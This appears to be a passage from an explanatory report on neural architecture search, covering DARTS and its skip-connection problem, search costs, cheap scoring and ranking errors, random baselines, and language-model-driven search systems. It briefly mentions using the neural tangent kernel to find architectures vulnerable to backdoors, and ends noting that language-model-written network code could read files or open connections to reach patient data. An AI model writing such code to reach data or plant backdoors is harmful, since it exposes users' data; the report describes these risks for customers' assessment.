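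The published explanations are fairly compatible. A skip connection makes a deep network easier to train because the signal used to adjust the weights can pass through it to earlier layers without fading. *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) gives a proof that a supernet with stronger skip connections trains faster. Raising the skip connection's $\alpha$ is therefore a quick way to lower the validation loss, and since the proportions must add up to one, the other operations' shares shrink. *Fair DARTS* (2019) adds that a skip connection is useful alongside a convolution, with the two outputs added together. The final step separates the two, and if the skip connection has the larger share, it removes the convolution.

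Zela and colleagues measured how sharply the validation loss curves as $\alpha$ moves away from its current value. Where it curves sharply, the final step from a mixture to a single operation can make performance much worse. Across 24 architectures from one of their search spaces, this curvature had a correlation of 0.867 with test error.

They used it to decide when to stop. If the smoothed curvature has grown by more than a third over five passes, the search ends and returns the architecture from five passes earlier. The errors below are for CIFAR10, averaged over three runs:

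| Operations allowed on each connection | DARTS | DARTS with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Two, selected in advance for each connection | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| Convolution, skip connection | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| Convolution, skip connection, zero | 4.12% | 3.71% |
| Convolution, noise | 6.95% | 4.17% |

The gain in the third row is well within the variation between runs, but the other gains are large. *DARTS+* (2019) also stops the search early. Zela and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which further limits overfitting while the supernet trains, also helps.

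Other fixes target the skip connection directly. A skip connection helps train the supernet and is also a candidate for the final network. *DARTS-* (2020) separates these two roles, so that helping with training no longer counts towards being selected. *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* adds separate penalties for skip connections and for the other operations. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) removes skip connections during the search and puts them back afterwards. In its tests, removing them made the results more consistent from run to run, and running the search for longer no longer made them worse.

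It's less clear whether the supernet's training is at fault. *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), a survey of DARTS and its successors, describes a variant, DARTS+PT, that changes only how the program picks the final operations. It disturbs the trained supernet to see which operations matter, instead of picking those with the largest $\alpha$, and skip connections no longer dominate. This suggests that a large $\alpha$ mostly reflects how much an operation helps the supernet train, which is a poor guide to how useful the operation is in the finished network. Too many skip connections may also affect how easily an attacker can fool the network.

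### What the searches cost

The usual unit is the GPU-day, one GPU running for one day. These are the costs of the landmark searches on CIFAR10:

| Search | Candidates trained separately during the search | Hardware and time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 800 GPUs, 14 to 28 days | 11,200 to 22,400 |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 500 GPUs, 4 days | 2,000 |
| Regularized evolution | 20,000 | 450 GPUs, about 7 days | About 3,150 |
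| ENAS, for cells | None | 1 GPU, 11.5 hours | About 0.5 |
| DARTS, with the trial step | None | 1 GPU, four runs of one day | 4 |

The first row is uncertain because Zoph and Le reported the number of GPUs but not how long they ran. White and colleagues give two weeks, Pham and colleagues 21 to 28 days, and Zoph and colleagues 28 days. The NASNet paper gives its total as 2,000 "GPU-hours". This must be a mistake, because 500 GPUs for four days is 2,000 GPU-days. Pham and colleagues give a slightly lower figure for NASNet, 450 GPUs for three to four days. The DARTS total leaves out the one GPU-day used to choose among the four results and the 1.5 GPU-days used to train the final network.

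The NASNet search took less computing time than the original search, partly because it looked for cells instead of whole networks and partly because it ran on newer chips. Zoph and colleagues estimated that their procedure was about seven times as efficient after accounting for the difference in chips.

The larger drop in compute came from sharing weights. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 candidates for 50 passes each through the training images, or 640,000 passes in total. Real and colleagues trained 20,000 candidates for 25 passes each, or 500,000 in total. ENAS made 310 passes to train its supernet, plus the controller's steps. It used the same kind of controller and the same learning rule as Zoph and Le, so a better way of choosing candidates can't explain the difference. Evolution chose its candidates quite differently, but it trained each one separately and used more compute than NASNet.

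Each DARTS run made only 50 passes through half of the training images, but the search still used more compute than ENAS. One reason is that the total includes all four runs. Another, according to *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Proximal Iterations* (2019), is that DARTS has to run every operation on every connection each time it updates the weights, whereas ENAS runs only the part of the network it has sampled.

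The searches that used less computation lost little accuracy. Liu and colleagues retrained the NASNet cell and one of the evolved cells under their own settings and got errors of 2.83% and 3.12%, against 2.76% for DARTS. On ImageNet, the DARTS cell's error was 26.7%, slightly worse than NASNet's 26.0% and about two points worse than the best evolved cell's. Searching on chest X-rays would take more computation because the images are much larger than CIFAR10's. Still, a hospital with one good GPU and someone who knew how to use it could probably run such a search itself.

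### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

All of these ideas have survived. In 2026, Shukla and colleagues presented DARTS, with the same alternating updates, as a standard example of nested optimisation. Researchers were still developing reinforcement-learning searches in 2024, as *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* shows. Woehrle and colleagues' 2026 search for sequence models was evolutionary.

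A language model now often proposes the changes, which is the main novelty. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) and *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) both combine a language model with evolution. In *CoLLM-NAS* (2025), the program sends a language model the latest architectures and their results, and prompts it to look for patterns and write a revised strategy for the next batch. The controller did a similar job with a formula, but the revised strategy is in plain English, so a person can read it.

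*Consensus-gated Multi-Agent Neural Architecture Search for Seismic Fault Segmentation* (2026) stays closer to evolution, though its changes are not random. Several language models must all agree on each change to a single line of designs, and the system can undo a change. The paper classes the controller, regularized evolution and DARTS as classical methods and criticizes them for being able only to rearrange parts that a person has listed. A language model that writes the network's code does not have that limit, so the customer can no longer use a fixed list of operations to see what the finished network might contain.

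## How are candidates judged, and does searching beat picking at random?

Every strategy needs a score for each candidate, even when a language model proposes the changes. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar estimate that fully training one candidate from the DARTS space on CIFAR10 takes about 4 GPU-hours. Most searches use scores that need less compute, but these can rank the candidates in the wrong order.

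### Cheaper scores

The simplest way to save time is to stop training early. Li and Talwalkar used a method called ASHA, which trains candidates for one pass through the data, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats this up to a maximum of 300 passes per candidate. Each candidate took 19 minutes on average.

An operator can also make the task smaller by scoring candidates on a fraction of the images, on shrunken images or in a smaller network. DARTS, for example, searches with a stack of 8 cells and then builds the final network from 20.

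A learned predictor is a separate model that estimates a candidate's accuracy from a description of its structure. It produces estimates almost instantly but must first be trained on examples. Chen, Gong and Wang (2021) report in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* that this takes 2,000 to 50,000 trained networks. They add that nobody had shown such a predictor working outside its own search space, so a new space requires new examples.

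A candidate inherits its weights from the supernet, so researchers can test it on the validation images without training it separately. In Li and Talwalkar's experiments, this took about 0.8 minutes per candidate, including a share of the time spent training the supernet.

Training-free scores are usually the cheapest. The program builds the candidate with random weights, measures some property of it, and never trains it.

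### How a cheap score picks the wrong winner

Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times and trained each resulting cell from scratch. They recorded the errors on CIFAR10 after 100 passes through the data and again after 600:

| Cell | Error after 100 passes | Error after 600 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.63% (2nd) | 2.92% (2nd) |
| 2 | 7.67% (3rd) | 2.77% (1st) |
| 3 | 8.38% (4th) | 3.00% (3rd) |
| 4 | 7.51% (1st) | 3.05% (4th) |

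An operator who stopped at 100 passes would have delivered cell 4, which learned quickly at first but then improved less than the others and ended up worst.

Researchers usually measure this kind of disagreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four cells make six pairs. Cell 3 stays behind cells 1 and 2, so two pairs keep their order, and the other four swap. Tau is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

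$$\tau = \frac{2 - 4}{6} \approx -0.33.$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

Four cells are too few to show that short training is unreliable, and their final errors are close together. Short training predicted rankings after longer training much better in a 2019 search for networks that label every pixel of an image. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* reports rank correlations between short and longer training of 0.73 for architectures from a trained controller and 0.90 for random ones.

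Even full training does not give a stable ranking. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 32 random architectures from the DARTS space twice, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. The two rankings had a tau of 0.48, so about one pair of architectures in four changed order. When they instead kept the seed and changed the number of cells, some architectures moved 18 places, but tau was 0.54, so changing the number of cells disturbed the ranking no more than changing the seed did.

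### Rankings from a supernet

The errors are larger when candidates share weights. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, measured them using NAS-Bench-101, a published table of 423,624 networks and their accuracies. They trained a supernet by giving each batch of images to a randomly chosen candidate, ranked up to 200 candidates by how they scored with the shared weights, and compared that ranking with the true one. Tau averaged 0.195 over ten runs, which means the supernet ranked the better of two candidates first about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

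Larger cells made the ranking worse. Tau fell steadily from 0.441 for cells of three nodes to 0.195 for cells of seven, where more candidates share the same weights. For 32 small recurrent cells that process text, tau averaged roughly zero.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether weight sharing was to blame by rerunning ENAS and giving its controller the true accuracies from the table instead of the supernet's scores. The average accuracy of the chosen networks rose from 91.83% to 93.54%. With shared weights, the best network from ten runs ranked 96,939th in the table, and ten random picks would have a 93% chance of including a better one. With true accuracies, the best network ranked 4,610th, and that chance fell to 10%. The controller could learn well from accurate scores, so the problem was the inaccuracy of the supernet's scores.

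Other ways of training a supernet may work better. Yu and colleagues acknowledge an earlier experiment on CIFAR10 that found a strong correlation between the results of shared and separate training. That experiment randomly dropped parts of the supernet during training. It also measured the correlation on a small sample of architectures, whereas Yu and colleagues used search spaces where the true accuracy of every architecture was available.

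### A score from an untrained network

One training-free score uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of numbers that describes how a training step on one input would change the network's output for another. The program takes a network with random weights and a small batch of images. For each image $x$ it calculates how much the output $z(x)$ would change if each weight changed slightly. For each pair of images, it multiplies these sensitivities weight by weight and adds up the products:

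$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial z(x)}{\partial w_p}\,\frac{\partial z(x')}{\partial w_p}.$$

The sum runs over all the weights $w_p$, including biases. A large value means that training on one image strongly moves the output for the other. The calculation needs no labels.

The eigenvalues of this table give the speeds at which the network would learn different patterns across the batch. In a very wide network, the fraction of pattern $i$ still unlearned after $t$ training steps is $e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Training becomes unstable if $\eta$ goes much above $2/\lambda_{\max}$, so the fastest pattern limits the learning rate for all the others. The condition number compares the fastest pattern with the slowest:

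$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

At half the maximum learning rate, the fraction of the slowest pattern still unlearned after $t$ steps is $e^{-t/\kappa}$, so when $\kappa$ is low, the network can learn every pattern in a reasonable number of steps.

The single neuron $z = wx + b$ is small enough to work through. A slight change in $w$ changes $z$ by $x$ times as much, and a change in $b$ changes $z$ by the same amount, so $\Theta(x,x') = xx' + 1$. For the inputs 1 and 3, the table is

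$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 10 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 11.66 and 0.34, so $\kappa \approx 34$. The fast pattern moves both outputs in the same direction. The slow one raises one output and lowers the other, which is what a classifier has to do if the two inputs belong to different classes. After ten steps, about 75% of it is still unlearned.

Now add a fixed operation that subtracts 2 from the input. The neuron receives −1 and 1, and the table becomes

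$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 2 and $\kappa = 1$. After ten steps the network has learned both patterns almost completely. The two architectures have the same number of weights, but the second is much easier to train.

Chen and colleagues found a tau of −0.42 between $\kappa$ and test accuracy on the 15,625 cells of NATS-Bench, which earlier papers call NAS-Bench-201. This means the network with the lower $\kappa$ was more accurate in about 71% of pairs. They combined $\kappa$ with a second score that measures how complicated a function the network can represent. This score counts the regions into which the network divides its inputs, with a different linear formula applying in each. Their search, TE-NAS, starts with every operation on every connection and repeatedly removes the ones that contribute least to the two scores. The search took 26 minutes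 on one GPU.

The networks TE-NAS found averaged 93.90% accuracy on CIFAR10, where the best network in the search space reaches 94.37%. That is a good result for a 26-minute search, but ResNet, a hand-designed network, reaches 93.97% in the same comparison. On CIFAR100, a version with 100 classes, TE-NAS's networks averaged 71.24% and ResNet reached 70.86%.

The theory behind $\kappa$ also has gaps. The formula for learning speeds assumes an extremely wide network, and *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found experimentally that the theory's predictions often fail at practical widths. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, points out that the score depends on the hypotheses that $\kappa$ tracks how easily a network trains and that ease of training tracks final accuracy. The second hypothesis is weaker because, although a network that cannot train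 will certainly perform badly, one that trains easily may still be too simple for the task.

The score is also biased toward certain architectures. Chen and colleagues found that those with the lowest $\kappa$ contain many skip connections, which DARTS also overuses. In *Unifying and Boosting Gradient-Based Training-Free Neural Architecture Search* (2022), the deepest network in the DARTS space had a higher $\kappa$ than all the wider ones in the comparison. *MONAS* (2024), a search for networks that run on microcontrollers, computes the score on only 32 images because more images take much more computation and barely improve the ranking. An attacker can also use the kernel, as *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) did to find vulnerable architectures without training them.

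### Random baselines

Most candidates in the most popular search spaces are good, so picking the wrong winner does little harm. There are two ways to test a search against chance. Random sampling picks one architecture without looking at any scores, so averaging its results over many repeats shows how well the average architecture performs. Random search tries many architectures and keeps the best. White and colleagues' rule of thumb is that $k$ fully trained candidates should include one from about the top $100/k$ per cent of the space, so a hundred tries should reach about the top 1 per cent.

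To compare search with random sampling, Yu and colleagues ran each search method ten times with different seeds, picked ten random architectures from the same space, and trained all the resulting architectures the same way. They used CIFAR10 and Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. For text, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Method | CIFAR10 accuracy | Penn Treebank perplexity |
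|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 96.48% | 60.13 |
| DARTS | 96.62% | 60.61 |
| ENAS | 96.76% | 59.88 |
| NAO | 96.86% | 61.99 |

Two of the three methods did worse than random picks on text, while all three did better on images, by less than half a point. Yu and colleagues conclude that the searches perform about as well as random selection. This slightly understates their results, because their statistical tests show that the small gains of ENAS and NAO on CIFAR10 are unlikely to be luck.

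Yang and colleagues made the same comparison for eight methods on five image datasets. For each combination, they trained eight searched architectures and eight random ones from the method's own search space. The searched architectures averaged below the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations, and only one method, PDARTS, beat the random average on all five datasets. On CIFAR10, the largest gain over the random average was 0.69 percentage points.

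They also explained why the gains are so small. They trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR10, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. Replacing the operations with a deliberately worse list changed accuracy by only 0.18 points. The training procedure mattered far more. Tricks such as hiding patches of the training images, training for longer and widening the network raised accuracy by over three points. With all these tricks, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time. When a paper introduces both a search method and a better training procedure, it is therefore easy to credit the gain to the wrong one.

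Li and Talwalkar tested random search, a stronger baseline. Earlier papers had given it very little computation. The ENAS paper tried one random architecture, and the DARTS paper tried 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS itself used, and they tested two versions. The first used ASHA to evaluate more than 700 architectures. The second trained a supernet on randomly chosen candidates, scored thousands of random architectures with the shared weights, and kept the best.

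| Method | Average CIFAR10 error | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with ASHA | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random search with a supernet | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| DARTS, rerun | 2.78% | 10 |

Li and Talwalkar picked the best of four trials by its error on the test images, both for DARTS and for the supernet version. Those two errors are probably a little too low, because they used the same images to choose the trial and to measure its error, but the comparison is still fair. DARTS was ahead by less than the usual variation between training runs. When the researchers repeated the supernet version five more times, the average error over all six runs was 2.92%, so their first result had been somewhat lucky.

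They also checked 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019, and found that none could be exactly reproduced. The search code had not been released for six of them, and the random seeds had not been published for the other six. Running the same search again could give a different architecture, and nobody could tell whether a published result was typical.

The evidence from other search spaces is more favourable to searching. In the segmentation experiment, 20 architectures from a trained controller reliably did better than 20 random ones. White and colleagues cite work in which random search does poorly in large, varied spaces. In einspace, evolution gained 15 points over random search. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) reports a weaker result for supernets. In one setting, a search with shared weights beat random search in only 61% of runs when both were given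 the same amount of time. Searching clearly beats picking at random when candidates differ a lot and the scores are accurate, but many well-known results come from spaces where candidates do not differ much and methods that score them inaccurately.

### Benchmarks that list every answer

Much of the early confusion arose because each team used its own search space and training procedure. A tabular benchmark such as NATS-Bench removes both differences, because every search method uses the same published results. Researchers can repeat a search many times with almost no computation and see how far each result is from the best architecture in the space. Yu and colleagues could isolate the harm from weight sharing only because NAS-Bench-101 already contained the true accuracies.

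NAS-Bench-101 covers cells of up to seven nodes with three possible operations (two convolutions and a pooling step). Its accuracies average 90.93% and reach 95.06%. They vary much more than those in the DARTS space, so a good search strategy can beat random picking by more. NAS-Bench-201 has fewer architectures but gives results on three image datasets. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) similarly provides precomputed values of 13 training-free scores across 28 tasks.

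The tables leave out any search space too large to train in full, including most of those used for real products. The images are tiny, and the hardest dataset in NAS-Bench-201 is a shrunken part of ImageNet on which the best network is only 47.31% accurate. Each table also fixes the training settings, so researchers can't use it to find out whether a mediocre architecture would do well with a different learning rate. A search method that wins on these tables might still be a poor choice for chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues warn about a similar problem with CIFAR10, because most methods had their settings tuned on it and gave more erratic results on the other four datasets.

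### Where search has paid off

The best case for NAS comes from tasks with a strict limit on speed or memory, where engineers must weigh many small choices. MnasNet is one example, and two later families of Google image models, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, also started from searches. A fair random baseline is possible for such tasks too. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) draws random networks whose latency is within a millisecond of the target, so that the search can't score better simply by choosing a slower network.

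Since 2024, some of the most ambitious work has applied search to existing language models. *Puzzle* (2024), from the chip maker NVIDIA, starts with a trained model and considers replacements for each of its blocks that use fewer computing resources. Each replacement learns to imitate the original block's output, so all of them can train in parallel. A mathematical optimiser then picks a combination that meets the limits on speed and memory. NVIDIA reports that the resulting models produce text 2.17 times as fast on a single H100 GPU and keep 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. This took at most 45 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training, compared with 15 trillion for the original Llama-70B.

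Later projects continue in this direction. In 2025, Gu, Hu and colleagues presented *Jet-Nemotron* as the product of "post neural architecture search", which redesigns a model after its original training. *LLMForge* (2026) cites that work and searches for language models suited to particular small devices. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) searched for a small model that mixes attention with other layer types, and reports over 1.21% higher accuracy than every baseline with 500 million weights.

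These are the developers' own figures. They compare the searched model with its original or with other models of the same size, which is the comparison a buyer cares about. They don't show how well a random combination of the same blocks would have done.

### What a customer can infer from a good score

Suppose the cloud service reports that its network classifies 94% of the hospital's 5,000 test X-rays correctly. If the hospital kept those images out of the search, the score is good evidence that the network works on similar X-rays, but weak evidence that the search helped. With 5,000 images, a score of 94% typically varies by about 0.3 points by chance, and the best search in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR10 comparison beat the average random architecture by only 0.69 points.

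The hospital could ask the service to train eight random architectures from the same search space, in the same way, and report their average score next to the winner's. It could also ask for the winner's results with several random seeds. If each network takes as long to train as it does on CIFAR10, the eight would need 32 GPU-hours. If the winner is no better than the average, the hospital has paid for a search it did not need, though it may still have a good classifier.

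A high score is even weaker evidence that the operator chose honestly. Yang and colleagues' 214 random architectures all scored within 1.4 points of each other. In a space like that, an operator who preferred a particular architecture for some other reason could deliver it with almost no loss of accuracy, and the customer would see nothing unusual in the score.

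## What changes when a language model designs the networks?

Researchers have used language models in three ways in architecture search. A model can propose changes to existing candidate networks inside an evolutionary search, write whole networks as code, or write the search space that a conventional algorithm explores. The choice matters to a customer because it determines whether anyone still has a fixed list of the parts a network can contain.

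### Proposing changes

A language model can replace the random changes in an evolutionary search by rewriting the program that defines each candidate network. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* why unrestricted rewriting works badly. One rewrite often changes both an operation and the way the rest of the program uses it. If the score then rises or falls, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Often the program crashes because its parts no longer fit together.

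The SPARK system makes the language model first choose whether to change the operations or the wiring, and then edit only the section of code that defines that part. An ordinary program rejects the edit if anything in the other section has changed, if the code does not parse, if its interface has changed, or if a trial input does not pass through the network correctly. Training begins only after the edit passes these checks.

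The team tested SPARK on CLRS, a benchmark of 30 tasks in which networks learn to imitate classical algorithms. SPARK's networks averaged 83.91% accuracy on inputs unlike the training data, against 80.89% for EvoPrompting, an earlier system of the same type, and 75.98% for the reference network. On one task, SPARK trained 57 candidates, which the team counts as 28.1 times more efficient than EvoPrompting. The 57 excludes rejected proposals, so the efficiency figure measures the training saved and gives little indication of how many programs the language model had to write.

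### Writing whole networks

Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, had a language model with 7 billion weights write complete CIFAR10 classifiers. A program ran each one in an isolated environment and trained it for one pass through the data. If accuracy reached 40% and the code was not a near copy of earlier code, the researchers added the network to a collection of examples. They then trained the language model further on that collection and repeated the cycle 22 times.

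To detect near copies, the program cuts each piece of code into short overlapping fragments and compares the two sets, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

It rejects a candidate when $J$ exceeds about 0.9. Two programs of 100 fragments each that share 95 have $J = 95/105 \approx 0.905$, so the second would be rejected. If they share 90, $J$ is 0.82 and the second counts as new. The test is lenient, and it compares the text of the code rather than the structure of the network.

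Average accuracy after one pass rose from 28.1% in the first cycle to 51.0% in the eighteenth, but the share of programs that ran at all began at 44.0%, peaked at 74.5% and ended at 41.8%. Khalid and colleagues do not claim that the networks would be good after full training, and one pass is a much shorter trial than the 100 passes that misranked the four DARTS cells.

### Writing the search space

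In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim introduce AgentNAS, a three-phase system built to separate the language model's contribution from that of the search.

In the first phase, a language model acts as a planner and proposes up to eight networks at a time, with training settings for each. Other copies of the model write the code and analyse the dataset. The pipeline trains each network for 30% of its planned length, up to a limit of one GPU-hour, and sends the scores back to the planner. This phase ends after 160 networks, after 64 successful ones in a row without an improvement, or when the planner stops it. The pipeline then trains the best eight in full and keeps the one with the best validation score as the seed.

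In the second phase, the language model turns the seed into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each. Some slots hold a whole stage of the network. Others sit between stages and do nothing unless the search chooses an extra operation for them. All the modules for a slot accept and return data of the same shapes, so they are interchangeable. With every slot full, the space contains

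$$8^{20} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{18}$$

networks, about as many as the DARTS space. An early version had a slot for every single operation, which gave up to $10^{90}$ combinations. One additional slot scales the learning rate, because a network of a different size may need a different one.

The third phase uses regularized evolution, the method that discards the oldest candidates, instead of a language model. It tries up to 160 combinations, and the pipeline again trains the best eight in full.

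With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, AgentNAS had a lower error than every published baseline on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from recognising hand gestures to predicting distances within proteins. The seed alone beat the baselines on ten of those 11, and the conventional search added one more, classifying heart rhythms.

Its largest gain was on Spherical, a task of classifying photographs warped onto a sphere. The seed's error was 45.08%, and the search reduced it to 38.71%, where the best published baseline had 48.23%. But these results come from one run per task. The team repeated six tasks with ten random seeds each, and the Spherical result turned out to be among the best of its ten. These are the average errors:

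| Task | Language model's seed | After conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 47.42% | 45.21% |
| CIFARTile | 10.34% | 9.09% |
| Chesseract (results of chess games) | 36.59% | 34.59% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures) | 8.10% | 8.21% |
| Darcy Flow (fluid flow) | 0.57% | 0.66% |
| Language (which language words come from) | 1.64% | 2.10% |

The average gain on Spherical is therefore about two points, not six. Jeong's team found the first three improvements statistically significant, though only the one on chess would remain significant after the usual correction for running six tests. On the other three tasks, the search made the average slightly worse. This could happen because the team always reported the best network other than the seed, even when the seed was better. That choice was fair, because otherwise a good seed could hide the fact that the search contributed nothing.

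To test where the gains came from, the team also replaced the seed with a standard hand-designed network, which had an error of 71.65% on Spherical. The second and third phases reduced this to 53.51% in 160 tries. Evolution in einspace had started from the same network and reached 66.37% in 500 tries. This suggests that the language model can write a good search space even around a network it did not design.

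The language model also chose the training settings, and most of the final network's lead over einspace on Spherical depended on them. When the team retrained that network with einspace's settings, its error rose from 38.71% to 58.83%. On CIFARTile, about two thirds of the lead remained after the same test, so the architecture accounted for more of the lead there.

Handing over to a conventional search makes sense because a language model's own proposals stop improving. The team kept asking for more networks until that happened, and compared the result with switching to evolution at the same total budget. Switching was better for several combinations of task and language model, though not for all. On Darcy Flow, all of Sonnet's alternatives kept the seed's most important operation, so evolution had nothing useful to select. Opus 4.6, a larger model, included an alternative to that operation,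 and evolution selected it.

Weaker models could design good seeds but did not always write a usable search space. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model with public weights, produced a better Spherical seed than Sonnet did, but some of the modules it wrote for the slots were defective. Its error rose during the search from 2.44% to 52.88% on the Language task and from 11.11% to 23.34% on CIFARTile. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly wrote spaces for Darcy Flow that failed the pipeline's checks. A customer therefore can't assume that a model that designs a good seed will also write a sound search space.

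Telling the language model what the data is about may not help either. On Chesseract, the error was 31.39% when the model saw only anonymous arrays and 35.34% when it knew they were chess positions. According to the logs, it tried fewer kinds of model when it knew the subject. On two arithmetic tasks built from images of digits, the same knowledge reduced the error by 1.5 and 2.5 points. These are single runs, but they suggest that a hospital should not expect a language model to do better just because it has read a lot about pneumonia.

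The 17 main runs cost about \$988 at rental prices, including \$220 for the language model. The tasks are small, and the team did not test large networks or networks that generate text or images.

### A tool or an agent

Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues at Sony (2026) argue in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* that the language model should decide much less. Their system is called LLMasTool. They object that models often write code that does not run and keep proposing designs that were common in their training data.

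LLMasTool first uses a program with fixed rules to extract 1,422 modules from the source code of three public libraries and PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. It represents each network as a tree, with the whole network at the top, modules below it, and settings such as filter size at the ends of the branches. A search step edits this tree by changing a setting, swapping a module, inserting or deleting one, combining several into a new one, or repeating a type of edit that worked before.

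An algorithm makes the broad decisions, and the language model settles the remaining details. The algorithm picks the type of edit, then decides whether the prompt should follow the model's preferences, go against them or leave the model little choice. It also supplies places in the tree and modules from the collection.

To pick the type of edit, the algorithm uses Thompson sampling. If an edit has raised accuracy $s$ times and failed $f$ times, the algorithm draws a possible success rate from the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+f)$, whose average is

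$$\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

The algorithm usually applies the edit with the highest draw. An edit that has worked three times out of four has an average draw of 0.67. An untried edit has an average of only 0.5, but its draws vary more, so it still sometimes has the highest one. The algorithm chooses the kind of prompt the same way.

The team compared versions of the system on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each version generated 100 networks and trained them for one pass:

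| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting network, no search | 24.21% |
| Language model rewrites the code | 28.62% |
| Language model chooses any edit to the tree | 33.44% |
| Algorithm makes the broad decisions | 36.18% |
| The same, and can repeat successful edits | 38.86% |
| The same, with Thompson sampling at both levels | 40.78% |

Restricting the language model to tree edits gained nearly five points over letting it write code. The fourth version fell to 34.00% without the prompts that left the model little choice. The collection of modules was just as important, since the full system reached 33.21% when it could use only basic PyTorch parts and those of the starting network.

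In a separate test on CIFAR10, with the same size limits as NATS-Bench's cell space, LLMasTool averaged 95.08% accuracy after trying 100 networks. The best cell in that space reaches 94.37%, so no search limited to those cells could match LLMasTool's result.

These experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, which limits the argument against agents. A model of that size may write poor code where Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write good code. Ten of AgentNAS's 11 wins came from networks that a language model had designed freely. The two teams agree that a language model's proposals level off and that an algorithm can then find combinations the model would not have proposed. They disagree about who should choose the overall design, and the answer may well depend on the model.

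### Claims of open-ended discovery

Some projects do without a fixed search space. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery (Novikov et al., 2025), repeatedly proposes designs and evaluates them. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) applies a similar loop to architectures and calls the result a shift from "automated optimization" to "automated innovation".

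The ASI-Arch system looks for new forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation, whereas with linear attention the computation only doubles. One group of language models, the Researcher, writes the code for a new design, using earlier results and about 150 notes from some 100 papers. The Engineer trains the network and repairs code that crashes. The Analyzer writes down what the result suggests, and the next round begins.

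ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million weights, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. The team trained about 150 of these at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. It then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01% accuracy over 14 tests, compared with 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor, and 51.04% for DeltaNet.

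The paper describes this as nearly three times Mamba2's gain, which is true but makes 0.97 points sound like more than it is. On the six tests that the search had not used, the five networks beat DeltaNet by only 0.29 points on average. One of the five scored below Mamba2 overall. All five trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory, so for many users the higher scores may not justify the extra time and memory.

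Most of the ideas were not new either. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where each component came from. In the 105 best designs, it attributed 48.6% of the ideas to the human literature, 44.8% to the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% to original invention. The team considers this desirable in such a specialised field, and they may be right. But the system was competently recombining known techniques more than making open-ended discoveries.

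The team also reran the pipeline twice with a different language model, for 120 results each. The best score rose in a similar way both times. This supports the claim that the search makes steady progress, but it does not test the large networks, and it is not an independent replication. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a later search in the same field, which evaluated 63 candidates. The winner, a variant of an earlier design called GDN2, was also tested at about 1.3 billion weights. The later search shows continued interest in the approach, but it found a different architecture, so it does not confirm the 105 from ASI-Arch.

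### What the customer now has to trust

A language model that writes code hands over a program, and the pipeline has to run that program to find out whether it works.

| System | What the language model writes | What limits the parts |
|---|---|---|
| LLMasTool | Details of edits to a tree | 1,422 modules from public code |
| AgentNAS | The seed, the scaffold and the modules for its slots | In the last phase, the modules written for that task |
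| SPARK | One section of a program at a time | A fixed interface and automatic checks |
| Khalid and colleagues | Whole networks | Instructions in the prompt and a limit on size |
| ASI-Arch | New designs as code | No fixed list |

The first new risk is to the machine that runs the search. AgentNAS's prompt lets the generated network use Python's standard library, which includes functions for reading files and opening network connections. If the hospital's X-rays are on the same machine, a faulty or malicious program could reach them unless the operator isolates the program.

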